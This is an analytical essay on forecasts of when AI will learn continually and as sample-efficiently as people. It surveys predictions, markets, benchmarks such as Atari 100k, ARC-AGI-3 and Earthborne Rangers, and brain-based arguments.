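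Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also gave 2032, but as his median for "things going crazy", meaning extremely rapid change. He expected AI to automate AI research before it matched the best human learners in sample efficiency. He also pointed out that computation matters to the definition of human-level sample efficiency. He estimated that a human lifetime of thought takes about 3 × 10^23 operations, and that developers would soon do training runs of 10^27 operations, over 3,000 times as many. AI that matched human sample efficiency without using more computation than a brain would become vastly superhuman almost immediately, but AI that needed far more computation for each example might not.

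Patel's date has moved little since then. In December 2025 he expected labs to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but thought that the human-level kind "may take another 5 to 10 years", which suggests roughly 2031 to 2036. In June 2026, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he saw no clear sign that training had become much more sample-efficient over the last few years, and he gave no new date.

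Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is far more optimistic. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, recorded in February 2026, Patel asked him when an AI editor with six months' experience would be as welcome as an equally experienced human. Amodei's hunch, which he called "more like a 50/50 thing", was that it would take one to three years. He was 95% to 99% sure it would happen within ten. He also saw a "good chance" of solving continual learning within a year or two.

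Amodei's editor might pass that test without learning as a person does. He described a system that looks at past interviews and edits, reads what viewers write online and asks the staff questions, which it could do by in-context learning. He thinks existing kinds of training, together with in-context learning, may be enough for most of what he expects from AI. He acknowledges models need much more data than people, but guesses that this "probably doesn't matter". Patel's 2025 bet specified how quickly and naturally the AI must learn, but in 2026 he asked only whether he would prefer the human, so an AI that had needed a million times a person's training data could still be the editor Amodei predicted.

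Amodei's colleague Sholto Douglas was bolder, predicting on the podcast *No Priors* that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way in 2026", according to gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026). With less than four weeks of the year left, this hasn't clearly happened, but people could disagree about what counts as "satisfying". Cursor's regular updates might be enough for a software company, but they wouldn't be enough for Patel, who wants an editor that learns his particular tastes.

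Some researchers think AI can do most office work without any such breakthrough. Trenton Bricken, also of Anthropic, told Patel in 2025 that even if AI progress stalled completely, companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years. Patel thought that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear in that case, because workers are valuable mainly for the context they build up. They disagree about how much of a job consists of common tasks that developers can train for in advance.

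### What dates for AGI imply

If a forecaster's definition of AGI requires continual learning, their probability of AGI by a given date is also a minimum for their probability of continual learning by that date.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he expected AGI in five to ten years (Kantrowitz 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*). He said AGI must have all the cognitive abilities of people, including the creativity of an Einstein or a Mozart, and he called learning almost a defining feature of it. He thought AGI probably needed one or two more big breakthroughs. His candidates included better memory, long-term planning and continual learning, which he said nobody had yet solved.

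Hassabis's estimate of the time to AGI then fell quickly. The Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper) traced the change in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In April he called AGI within five years very likely, in June he gave three to five years, and in October two to three. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, puts the last range at roughly 2028 or 2029 and notes that news outlets disagree about some of his earlier figures.

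Between January and October, the middle of his range moved from about mid-2033 to about spring 2029. If he still thinks AGI needs continual learning, he now expects continual learning by 2029 too. But it is hard to tell whether he has seen progress on learning or has become more optimistic about AI in general. 澎湃新闻 cites progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he also runs, as one reason for the new date. Progress there is good evidence that AI can help science, but weak evidence of how much practice a model needs to learn a new job.

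Anthropic also told the US government in its March 2025 recommendations, quoted in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic defined this partly as intellect that matches or exceeds that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The forecast is much less informative about learning speed than Hassabis's, because Amodei believes a system could reach that level by training on enormous amounts of data.

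Richard Sutton, who helped found modern reinforcement learning, thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence and that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and his former student Khurram Javed describe Oak Lab, their new company for agents that learn continually from their own experience. The company is aiming for a trillion-parameter system that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain, so its target includes compute efficiency as well as continual learning. Sutton gives no date, and it would be a mistake to turn his confidence that forgetting is curable into a probability by 2043.

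### Forecasts that limit practice

None of these forecasts specifies how much experience the AI may use. A survey or market can do so by asking when an AI will reach a given level of skill within a fixed amount of practice.

AI Impacts, a group that surveys machine-learning researchers, did this in 2016. It asked when several tasks would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do them within a year if it chose to. Three of the tasks limited practice:

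- Beat human novices at half of all Atari video games after 20 minutes of play on each. The median answer was 6.6 years, or about early 2023.
- Play a randomly chosen computer game about as well as a novice after less than ten minutes, with training on other games allowed. The median was 12.4 years, or about the end of 2028.
- Beat the best Go players after no more games than those players have played. The median was 17.6 years, or about early 2034.

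In the Go question, the suggested number of games a champion plays in a lifetime was 50,000. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program DeepMind published in 2017, played 4.9 million games before it surpassed the AlphaGo version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

The date forecast for the Atari task has passed, but it is hard to say whether the researchers were right. In 2021, EfficientZero beat typical human scores after two hours of play per game. That is six times the survey's 20-minute limit, although the survey only required beating novices at half the games. Laboratories have little commercial reason to attempt the exact task, and the survey's definition of "feasible" doesn't require that anyone attempt it. The task may therefore have become feasible on time without anyone demonstrating it.

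Metaculus, a forecasting website, uses a similar limit in its long-running question about the first "weakly general" AI. A single system must learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play. The rule counts hours of play inside the game, so running the game faster or on many machines doesn't help. At 60 frames a second, the limit is about 22 million frames, while standard Atari experiments have often used 200 million.

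The same system must also pass a demanding conversation test, answer tricky questions about what pronouns refer to, and do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The SAT condition allows fewer than ten past exams in the training data. In 2020 that was a sensible way to test whether a system could generalise from a few examples. But developers now train language models on huge collections of web pages that probably contain many past exams, so a model could be good enough to pass and still be ineligible. Since the system must meet all four conditions, the forecast date depends on whichever is met last, and that condition may have nothing to do with learning speed.

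Manifold's *Benchmark Gap #2*, a play-money prediction market, is more directly about sample efficiency. The starting point is when some algorithm has human-level sample efficiency on five standard tests: Atari games, Minecraft, chess, Go and StarCraft II. Traders forecast how many more years it will take to reach the same efficiency on essentially all big-budget video games. In April 2026 their forecast was 1.6 years.

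The market's rules count experience in frames, games or time, and use the average human as the standard. An algorithm must finish at least 90% of the games in no more than the average human completion time. It must also complete popular challenge runs and achieve a top-100 speedrun (a race to finish a game as fast as possible) on at least 90% of the games, with about as much speedrun practice as human speedrunners get. A top-100 speedrun requires expert skill, far beyond the average-human standard used for completion times.

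The rules also allow pre-training on data that contain no frames from the games, and the use of any guide that human players can read. Developers may use a different model for each game. These choices are reasonable, since a human player has years of experience with objects, maps and other games. But an AI could meet the standard mainly because it starts with more knowledge, rather than because it learns better. Another market in the series is meant to separate these two explanations. It forecasts the delay between a model with experience of other tasks reaching human-level sample efficiency and a model without that experience doing so. The expected delay was 12 months.

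Neither market forecasts when its starting point will arrive. A gap of 1.6 years could be right even if the starting point didn't arrive until 2060. A related market with a date gave a 47% chance that in 2028 an AI will play randomly selected computer games at human level without any practice. That is close to the researchers' 2016 median for a similar task, though the ban on practice makes the market's version stricter.

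In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, one forecaster argued that most of the apparent gap between human and machine sample efficiency comes from unfair comparisons. In the comments, he gave a 60% chance, without setting a date, that a much larger version of a known method, EfficientZero V2, could learn to drive as well as a human from about two years of varied driving experience.

Two years of driving around the clock is about 17,500 hours. That is nearly 600 times the 30 hours of practice a teenager might have, but only about a sixth of the teenager's waking hours so far. The 60% therefore refers to a system that would need less total experience than a person's whole life provides, though much more driving than a person needs. The author thought the system would also need over a thousand times as much memory as Tesla's current in-car computer, so nobody is likely to test the claim in an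 ordinary car soon.

AI researcher Steven Byrnes proposed a tougher test. A general learning algorithm would spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, videos and books, then get 30 hours in a real car with minimal instruction. He thought no existing algorithm could learn to drive this way, because companies would surely have preferred it to the methods Waymo and Tesla have had to use. The post's author agreed that a few algorithmic ideas were still missing, but did not agree that this approach would be so much easier, given the size of the model. The 60% estimate is therefore compatible with believing that human-like learning still needs an invention.

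Expert panels have mostly asked about the results of AI progress rather than algorithmic breakthroughs. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks a panel of AI experts, economists and experienced forecasters about matters such as AI's use at work and the spread of driverless taxis. Driverless taxis could spread rapidly because of better learning or because of a larger fleet and more data, so such answers are weak evidence about a breakthrough.

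### How far to trust these numbers

Manifold's figure of 1.6 years deserves very little weight. Only about seven people had traded, using a few hundred units of play money, and the market doesn't close until 2040. Someone who knew the figure was wrong would gain almost nothing by correcting it. The market's detailed rules are more useful than its price.

Surveys have many more respondents, but their answers depend heavily on wording. In its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, AI Impacts asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. It asked others the same question about every occupation, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. Occupations are made of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, yet the second date is 69 years later. Small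 differences in wording, such as those between "solve continual learning", "learn as well as a human" and "replace my editor", might also produce large gaps between forecasts.

The 2016 survey also shows that researchers can be very wrong about how soon AI will master skills it can practice without limit. Their median forecast for AI matching the best students in the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest, was 33.8 years, or about 2050. In November 2025, DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, above the best student's 90. The researchers' median for StarCraft was six years, but DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the game's top league in three, after 13,300 years of self-play according to the LessWrong post.

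These successes relied on more data and practice than any person could get through, which the three limited tasks rule out, so they don't show that everything will come sooner than researchers think. Early success at the Putnam is a good reason to distrust pessimism about what AI will be able to do, but a much weaker reason to expect AI to do it after little practice.

Amodei's forecasts are also hard to judge. In 2023 he told Patel that within three years people would struggle to distinguish an AI from a well-educated human during an hour's conversation. In their 2026 interview Patel agreed that the prediction had come true, but said he had expected such a system to automate large parts of white-collar work, which it hadn't. Amodei also predicted in 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. He says this came true at Anthropic and for many of its customers, and that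 people misread it as a forecast that companies would need 90% fewer engineers. Forecasts about continual learning therefore need a test that people agree on before the date arrives.

Most of these forecasters also have money or reputation at stake. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion by November 2025, and he described its technical approach as its main distinction. He benefits if investors believe that existing methods will stall and that a better one is within reach. Sutton and Javed benefit from much the same belief. Anthropic needs investors to believe that its present methods will keep working. These interests don't make anyone wrong. They conflict on whether AI needs a breakthrough, but they all favor predicting that great progress is near, so agreement about that is weaker evidence than it looks.

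The laboratories' spending on teaching models specific skills is another clue to what they expect. Patel argues that companies wouldn't pay so much to teach models to use web browsers and Excel if they expected models to learn these skills on the job soon. Amodei answers that the aim is wide generalisation, as when earlier models improved at a wide range of tasks once developers trained them on the whole internet instead of a narrow set of texts. Teaching a skill once is also cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately, which Patel accepts for common tools. So the spending suggests that laboratories don't expect models to learn like humans within months, but it fits a date of 2029 about as well as 2035.

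The individual forecasts are not independent either. Patel interviewed Sutskever, Amodei, Sutton, Douglas and Bricken. Kokotajlo and Greenblatt were replying to his essay. People who discuss the same arguments with each other may make the same mistakes, and averaging their dates would hide that.

The table groups the main numbers by how comparable they are. The first five are about learning at roughly a human level, mostly at work. Putting the others on the same scale would require further assumptions.

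| Forecast | What has to happen | Number | Comparability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel, June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as quickly and naturally as a person | 50% by 2032 | Directly comparable with Kokotajlo's |
| Kokotajlo, June 2025 | The same | 50% by the end of 2028 | Directly comparable with Patel's |
| Sutskever, November 2025 | A system learns as well as a person, then surpasses people | 5 to 20 years | Roughly comparable, but has no probability |
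| Patel, December 2025 | Human-level continual learning | 5 to 10 years after the first versions | Roughly comparable, but has no probability |
| Amodei, February 2026 | An AI video editor is as good as a human after six months | About 50% within one to three years, 95–99% within ten | Roughly comparable, but any way of reaching the result counts |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | AI learns nearly all human work faster than people do | 40% by 2043 | Assumes the basic algorithms exist, and includes physical work |
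| Douglas, early 2026 | Continual learning solved "in a satisfying way" | During 2026 | No agreed test |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI with all human cognitive abilities | 2 to 3 years | Gives only a latest date for the learning methods that AGI needs |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | AI beats novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes | 50% by about 2023 | One narrow skill |
| LessWrong post, 2026 | A larger version of a known method learns to drive from two years of experience | 60% | No date, and no new invention |
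| Manifold, April 2026 | Human-level sample efficiency spreads from five tests to nearly all big-budget games | 1.6 years | Measures only the gap between two events |

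## How much more efficiently do people learn than AI systems?

Patel and Sutskever both base their forecasts partly on the belief that people learn from far less experience than machines do. Measurements of the difference vary enormously. By one count, a frontier model takes in up to a million times as many words as a child, but on another measure, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solves unfamiliar puzzles in about half as many moves as a person.

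Both figures can be right because they are counted from different starting points. The word count includes everything the model has read since its weights were random, while the move count includes only the moves a trained model makes in a new game. Other tests also start from random weights but allow only a few hours of practice. A ratio measured in one of these settings is very weak evidence about the others.

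### Training from scratch

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 18 years of 16-hour days, that comes to about 210 million words, which he rounds to 200 million tokens. The LessWrong forecaster who debated driving with Byrnes uses a figure of 100 million words by age 12. Even that may be too high, since recordings of adults talking near small children suggest only a few million words a year.

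Patel estimates that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Published figures for open models range from about 15 trillion (DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1) to 40 trillion (Llama 4 Scout). Dividing 10 trillion by 200 million gives a ratio of 50,000, and dividing 100 trillion gives 500,000. The table shows the ratios for other ages and amounts of training data.

| A person's language | 10 trillion tokens | 40 trillion tokens | 100 trillion tokens |
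|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million words, as a toddler | 330,000 times | 1.3 million times | 3.3 million times |
| 100 million words, by age 12 | 100,000 times | 400,000 times | 1 million times |
| 200 million tokens, by adulthood | 50,000 times | 200,000 times | 500,000 times |

(The top two rows treat a word as one token. An English word is closer to 1.3 tokens, so those ratios should be about a quarter lower.)

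These ratios compare how much data each learner took in, not how much each needed to reach the same skill. A model that has read 40 trillion tokens can write in dozens of languages and answer questions about tax law and organic chemistry, which no 12-year-old can do. Measuring sample efficiency requires comparing learners at the same skill level or on the same amount of data.

The BabyLM challenge is a yearly contest in which language researchers train a model on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller version. The organisers test each model's grammar and general understanding of language. One test checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to a correct sentence than to a nearly identical one with a mistake in it. In the first round, in 2023, the organisers found that the best entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Many teams tried giving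 their models easy text before hard text, as parents and schools do, but this barely helped.

A machine can learn a lot of grammar from as many words as a child hears, but conversation seems to need far more. *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) relays an *MIT Technology Review* interview with the Stanford cognitive scientist Michael Frank. He says toddlers start producing recognisable sentences after 10 to 30 million words, while GPT-2, a 2019 model, would produce only nonsense after training on 30 million.

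Frank is giving an expert's illustration, not reporting a controlled experiment. GPT-2 is also a weak baseline because its designers meant it for large amounts of text, whereas the best BabyLM teams chose designs that suit small amounts. But the contest's tests leave out most of what a toddler does with language, such as asking for a particular cup or complaining that someone took it. Machines look much closer to children on tests of grammar than they would on tests of using language to get things done.

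### Counting what children see and hear

Children also see the things they hear about, such as cups and dogs, whereas a model trained only on text does not. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated in 2024 that the two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, each carrying 10 bytes a second. At that rate, they would carry 1.15 million gigabytes over the 16,000 hours a child has been awake by the age of four, about 57 times as much data as a 10-trillion-token text training set.

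The LessWrong forecaster thinks LeCun's figure is several times too high. Measurements of guinea-pig eyes suggest about 10 bits per fibre per second, an eighth of what LeCun assumed, and a person's two eyes mostly see the same things. That leaves about 12 million bits a second, and a 12-year-old has been awake for about 200 million seconds:

$$1.2 \times 10^{7} \times 2 \times 10^{8} = 2.4 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bits}.$$

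If each token carries about four bits of real information, forty trillion tokens hold about 1.6 × 10^14 bits. By this count, the gap reverses, and the child has taken in 15 times as much information as the model.

Patel counts the senses too and reaches the opposite conclusion. He puts a person's total by adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. If it is 100 billion, a frontier model has had 100 to 1,000 times as much. The two estimates differ mainly in how many tokens a second of sight counts for. Patel's 100 billion is about 260 tokens for each waking second, while 12 million bits a second would be 3 million tokens. Most of what the eye sends to the brain repeats what it sent a moment before, so the useful amount must be well below 3 million, but nobody knows how far below.

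Patel and Byrnes both doubt that all this sensory data matters much for general intelligence. Byrnes estimates that vision supplies over 99% of the brain's sensory data, yet people who are blind from birth or deafblind are about as capable as anyone else at tasks that don't directly depend on the missing senses. Patel adds that deaf people who sign and read manage with far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. Byrnes also points out that anyone who counts a child's visual data should count the images that frontier models train on. The ratios in the table are therefore probably a better guide to learning law or history than ratios that include eyesight, though eyesight should probably be included when the task is learning to drive.

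### Driving and StarCraft

Patel puts a teenager's driving practice at about 20 hours. According to the LessWrong forecaster, Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is about 330 million hours, or nearly 17 million times the teenager's practice.

If all of the teenager's roughly 93,000 waking hours count as experience, the ratio falls to about 3,600, which fits Patel's estimate of three to four orders of magnitude. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles represent only about 70 times as many hours as the teenager has been awake, though Waymo also trains its software on billions of simulated miles.

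These figures are rough because a fleet doesn't learn equally from every mile it drives. It keeps accumulating miles after its software already drives well, and it learns very little from an hour on an empty motorway. The companies also want cars that handle extremely rare events, which most new drivers have never faced. Correcting for all this could easily shrink a thousandfold gap to a hundredfold one, but is unlikely to close it.

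DeepMind's AlphaStar has a better-documented training history. It started by imitating 971,000 human games, about 18 years of play at ten minutes a game, and then played against versions of itself. DeepMind didn't publish a total for the self-play, but the forecaster worked it out from the paper. Twelve training setups each generated about 25,000 steps a second for 44 days, and a step covered about 0.369 seconds of game time:

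$$12 \times 25{,}000 \times 0.369 \times 44 \times 86{,}400 \approx 4.2 \times 10^{11}\ \text{seconds}.$$

That is about 13,300 years, or 1,100 years for each setup. Someone who reached the same league after 10,000 hours of practice would have played for a little over one year. The whole system therefore played for about 12,000 times as long as that person, and a single setup for about 1,000 times as long.

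AlphaStar's ratio partly reflects DeepMind's priorities. DeepMind wanted to win, simulated games were easy to produce, and the network started with no information about maps, armies or anything else. Today's language models are trained on far broader material before developers add specific skills, so a lack of prior knowledge no longer explains why those skills would take so much data to learn. Patel argues that they still require enormous amounts, and estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of human experts to write examples and grading rules. A person who can already program needs far less instruction to learn another programming language.

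He infers this from job advertisements and the revenue of companies that sell training data, not from an experiment. Developers may also buy more data than a model needs for ordinary competence, because they want it to be reliable for millions of users. Even so, an AI company is unlikely to pay for hundreds of experts if ten would be enough, so models still seem to learn less efficiently than people after pre-training.

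### Two hours of Atari

The Atari 100k test limits practice directly. A program gets 100,000 decisions in each of 26 Atari games. Each decision lasts four frames, so it sees 400,000 frames, or a little under two hours of play. The human scores come from a professional games tester whom DeepMind gave about two hours of practice on each game. Researchers then convert the program's score to a common scale,

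$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{program} - \text{random play}}{\text{human} - \text{random play}},$$

on which 0 is as good as pressing buttons at random and 1 is as good as the tester.

EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, had a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29. It builds a world model, a learned simulator of the game, from the frames it has seen. Before each move, it samples a few possible actions and tries the promising ones in the simulator. It also revisits old play with its latest model, so it can learn from one real experience several times.

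The mean makes the program look better than it is. The program scored about 23,000 on *Demon Attack* to the tester's 2,000, and that game alone adds over 0.4 to the average of all 26. According to the LessWrong forecaster, EfficientZero V2 beat the tester on 15 games and lost on 11, some of them badly. It scored about 100 to the tester's 70,000 on *Private Eye*, a detective game where the player searches a large map for clues. The tester beat every deep reinforcement-learning program in the comparison on nine games, most of which require long searches or long plans before the player scores any points.

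People bring knowledge to those games that the program doesn't have. In 2018, Dubey and colleagues measured how much this helps by redrawing a simple platform game so that ladders no longer looked like ladders and monsters no longer looked dangerous. Players needed under two minutes to finish the original but over twenty with the main cues hidden, and many said they had resorted to memorising moves. The tester's lead on *Private Eye* is therefore weak evidence of a better learning method, and the program's wins in most of the games are more impressive because it started without that knowledge.

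Byrnes objects to counting only real play when measuring how fast an AI learns. AlphaZero trained on tens of millions of chess games, and he wouldn't call it a fast learner even if all but a hundred of them had been simulated internally. People can't attend to the world while they replay a game mentally, so mental practice takes up waking time, whereas a computer can do as much simulated practice as its owners will pay for. This is a good reason not to treat EfficientZero V2 as a model of how people learn. The objection matters less to a company whose robot breaks expensive plates as it learns, because simulated practice doesn't break any. Atari 100k measures sample efficiency, so a program can score well on it while using compute very inefficiently.

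Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) obtained diamonds in Minecraft without first practising in the real game. Finding a diamond takes thousands of decisions in the right order. Dreamer 4 learned a simulator of the game from 2,500 hours of recordings of paid players, then practised inside that simulator. The simulator learned most of how actions change the game even when only 100 of those hours included a record of which keys the players had pressed.

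Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing, without practicing in the real game. Recordings can evidently replace trial and error for a long and complicated task, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders hoped. But a person would need more than a year of full-time watching to get through 2,500 hours, and most people find their first diamond much sooner than that.

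### Unfamiliar puzzles

Unlike Atari programs, which start with random weights, frontier models have already been trained on most of the world's text. ARC-AGI-3 measures how quickly they can apply that training to new situations. It is a collection of small games without instructions, so a player has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public, who weren't selected for puzzle skill, and paid them $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. This is a fairly demanding standard because it excludes people who got stuck. A system that finishes a level by trying everything gets less credit than one that works out the rules.

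Scores have risen extremely quickly. The March figure below comes from the foundation's launch paper, the September figures from ARC Prize, and the standard scores for November from Mowshowitz's newsletter. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the 100%.

| Date | System | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Best frontier models | Under 1% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
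| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |

In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup uses OpenAI's own software, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long sessions to fit in the context window. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels.

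Some of what looked like slow learning in the summer was therefore forgetting. People remember why they made their last move, so the adapted setup is arguably the fairer comparison with them. But ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to cope with the standard setup, which also treats every company's model the same way.

In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize found that once frontier models had grasped how a game worked, they usually played it about as efficiently as people. It had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines, because even a successful AI might need to explore a lot more.

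The action count depends on planning as well as learning. A player who understands the rules but takes a roundabout route uses extra actions, and computers are very good at finding short routes. Astra also kept precise notes of positions and rules, while the human players had no scratch pad. Developers have known since March what kind of game to expect, so they may have trained their models on similar ones. That could explain some of the rise from under 1% to 79%, though a model still has to learn each new game.

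Astra beat the typical successful player on sample efficiency in these games, but it cost far more. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, enough to pay people for nearly 1,500 attempts at a game, before bonuses. ARC Prize calculates that electricity equal to the energy a brain uses during a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. The games are also short, with fixed rules and a definite end, unlike nearly all jobs.

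### Getting better with repeated play

Epoch AI, a research group, built a slower test around *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure board game about exploring a wilderness. The part that Epoch uses takes an experienced player two to four hours. Epoch gives models the rules, a way to look up cards, a map and a folder for notes. The models play many times, and Epoch tells them that only the last few attempts count.

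Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found that, as of July 2026, AI models' scores stayed flat over as many as 30 playthroughs. Newer models scored higher than those from a year earlier, but they were already better on their first attempt.

The records of play showed two failures. In this game, the player loses cards when obstacles and animals tire the character, and the day ends when the cards run out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round this way and gets about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and got fewer than eight rounds a day, not many more than the five that random play gets.

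The models also barely experimented. Players choose their own deck from 32 broad types, and the best deck may score twice as much as the worst, but each model used one type for at least half of its practice runs. Advice from an experienced player raised scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives out of 21, so the models often failed to use information even when they had it. A more detailed guide later helped more. These early results come from only one to three runs per model, and the human standard was a single expert who had completed 20 objectives.

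*Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (Guo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) found something similar a month later with shorter games and more people. Its 32 participants, including master's and doctoral students, played 709 games in all. Each played one game at least 11 times: Four in a Row, Othello on a small board, or CircleCat, where the player builds walls to trap a cat. None had recent experience of their game.

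Every game had an obvious but often bad move. In Othello, beginners like to flip as many discs as possible, which can leave them with few good moves later. A computer gave each possible move *a* in a position *s* a value V(*s*, *a*). Guo and colleagues called a position a trap if the obvious move *g* was much worse than the best one, and then measured

$$\text{trap avoidance} = \frac{\text{number of traps where } V(s,a) > V(s,g)}{\text{number of traps}}.$$

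The typical participant got better at this within about ten games. In Four in a Row, 11 of 12 people improved at the positions where a good move mattered most, and in Othello 10 of 11 did. If each person were as likely to get worse as better, results at least that good would occur less than 1% of the time. The evidence is weaker for one Othello skill, keeping one's own options open while limiting the opponent's. Only 7 of 11 people improved at it, and at least that many would improve by chance about 27% of the time.

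Guo and colleagues then tested four published designs for "self-evolving" agents, most of which save lessons from past games and feed them back to a language model. Each agent played 128 games of each type. The agents sometimes improved for a while and then got worse again. Many wrote down sensible advice, such as checking for threats or cutting off the cat's shortest path, but didn't apply it when choosing a move. In Four in a Row, some misjudged where a falling piece would land.

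This shows that people's improvements lasted better. As Fukai (2026) points out in *Guo ら*, it doesn't show that people learned faster, because the agents played far more games than most people did. People's improvements were also modest. Fukai reports from Guo and colleagues' paper that the typical participant's win rate rose from 0% to 10% in Four in a Row but stayed at 0% in Othello and 20% in CircleCat. They also deliberately left out programs that train on the game itself, which with enough practice can often beat any ordinary player.

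The board-game results changed soon afterwards. *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a proper human comparison that Epoch AI had by August. Epoch AI recruited 15 people with varying experience of games, two of whom dropped out early. It paid the rest $30 an hour, plus bonuses for high scores, for up to ten playthroughs in nearly the same conditions as the models. A person's learning score is their best result in the final two playthroughs minus their best in the first two. A model's learning score is its best result in the last two of ten playthroughs minus its best in a separate two-playthrough run, in which it tries to score well immediately.

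The human measure may be a little generous because people knew their early games wouldn't count, but Epoch AI read through the records and saw nobody wasting those games.

GPT-6 Astra then got a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page. The best human player had used the same card, but Epoch banned it because it lets players skip most of the tactics that the test is meant to measure. Finding such a trick is a legitimate discovery, but when one discovery raises scores so much, the test can't be used to distinguish good learners from lucky ones.

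By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from the extra practice in one version of the experiment, and other frontier models had gained two or three. Ou then found in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs, and that they improved almost as much as people did. Frontier models went from no measurable learning to nearly human learning on this game in about five months.

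Thirteen people are a small sample, and the comparison depends on how well each player does at first. Someone who starts by completing 15 objectives can gain at most six, while a beginner who completes three can gain 18, so two equally good learners may get very different scores. The models also learn only through notes and summaries. Generality Labs, which audited the test for Epoch AI in July, found that the models left contradictions in their notes and cluttered the notes with irrelevant anecdotes. It suggested making the models reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because keeping useful notes is part of what it wants to measure, but it accepts that models might learn more with better support.

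The test is also short. Ten playthroughs would take an experienced person 20 to 40 hours, roughly a working week, whereas Patel's test for an AI video editor lasts six months on the job.

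## Does the human brain show that a better learning method exists?

The human brain learns to speak from tens of millions of words and to drive from a few dozen hours of lessons. Because the brain is a physical object, some physical process can learn from that little experience. If a computer can carry out an equivalent process, then there is a method for machines to learn as efficiently as people, even if no one has found it yet.

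Sutskever and Byrnes both argue that the human brain shows a better learning method exists, and this is probably the best reason to expect that someone will eventually invent one. Their critics mostly dispute what the brain's process consists of. An adult who masters a new game in two minutes draws on genes, a childhood and a culture, as well as whatever rule the brain uses to change its connections. AI researchers need to find a better rule if most of the speed comes from the brain's rule, but if it comes from the other factors, they may be able to keep their current rules and have machines start with more built in or already learned.

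### The case for a better method

Byrnes thinks the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, runs roughly the same learning algorithm everywhere and starts with random connections. It consists of about 100 million similar units, each with about six layers of cells. People used it to invent farming, science and rockets, although it evolved for a very different life. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of theories about what the layers do, but nobody has turned one into a program that can do what the cortex does. Byrnes concludes that an important algorithm is still undiscovered.

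He doesn't expect developers to reach it by enlarging language models, which he thinks get nearly all their ability from imitating human text. One of his examples is Nicaraguan Sign Language, a language with its own grammar that deaf children created without having one to copy. A language model trained on data that contained no language would not start producing any. The example is good evidence that children do more than imitate, but weaker evidence of a better general method, because children may have an inborn talent for grammar in particular.

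Byrnes also expects the algorithm to need very little computation. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave a 75% chance that one high-end gaming graphics card of the time could run an AGI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, after a few years of work on the software. He estimated that 10^13 to 10^14 signals pass through the brain's synapses (the connections between neurons) each second, and treated 10^14 operations a second as a very conservative upper limit on what an AGI would need. The RTX 4090 gaming card does about 8 × 10^13 operations a second. In 2025 he guessed that one such card would also be enough to train the system from scratch.

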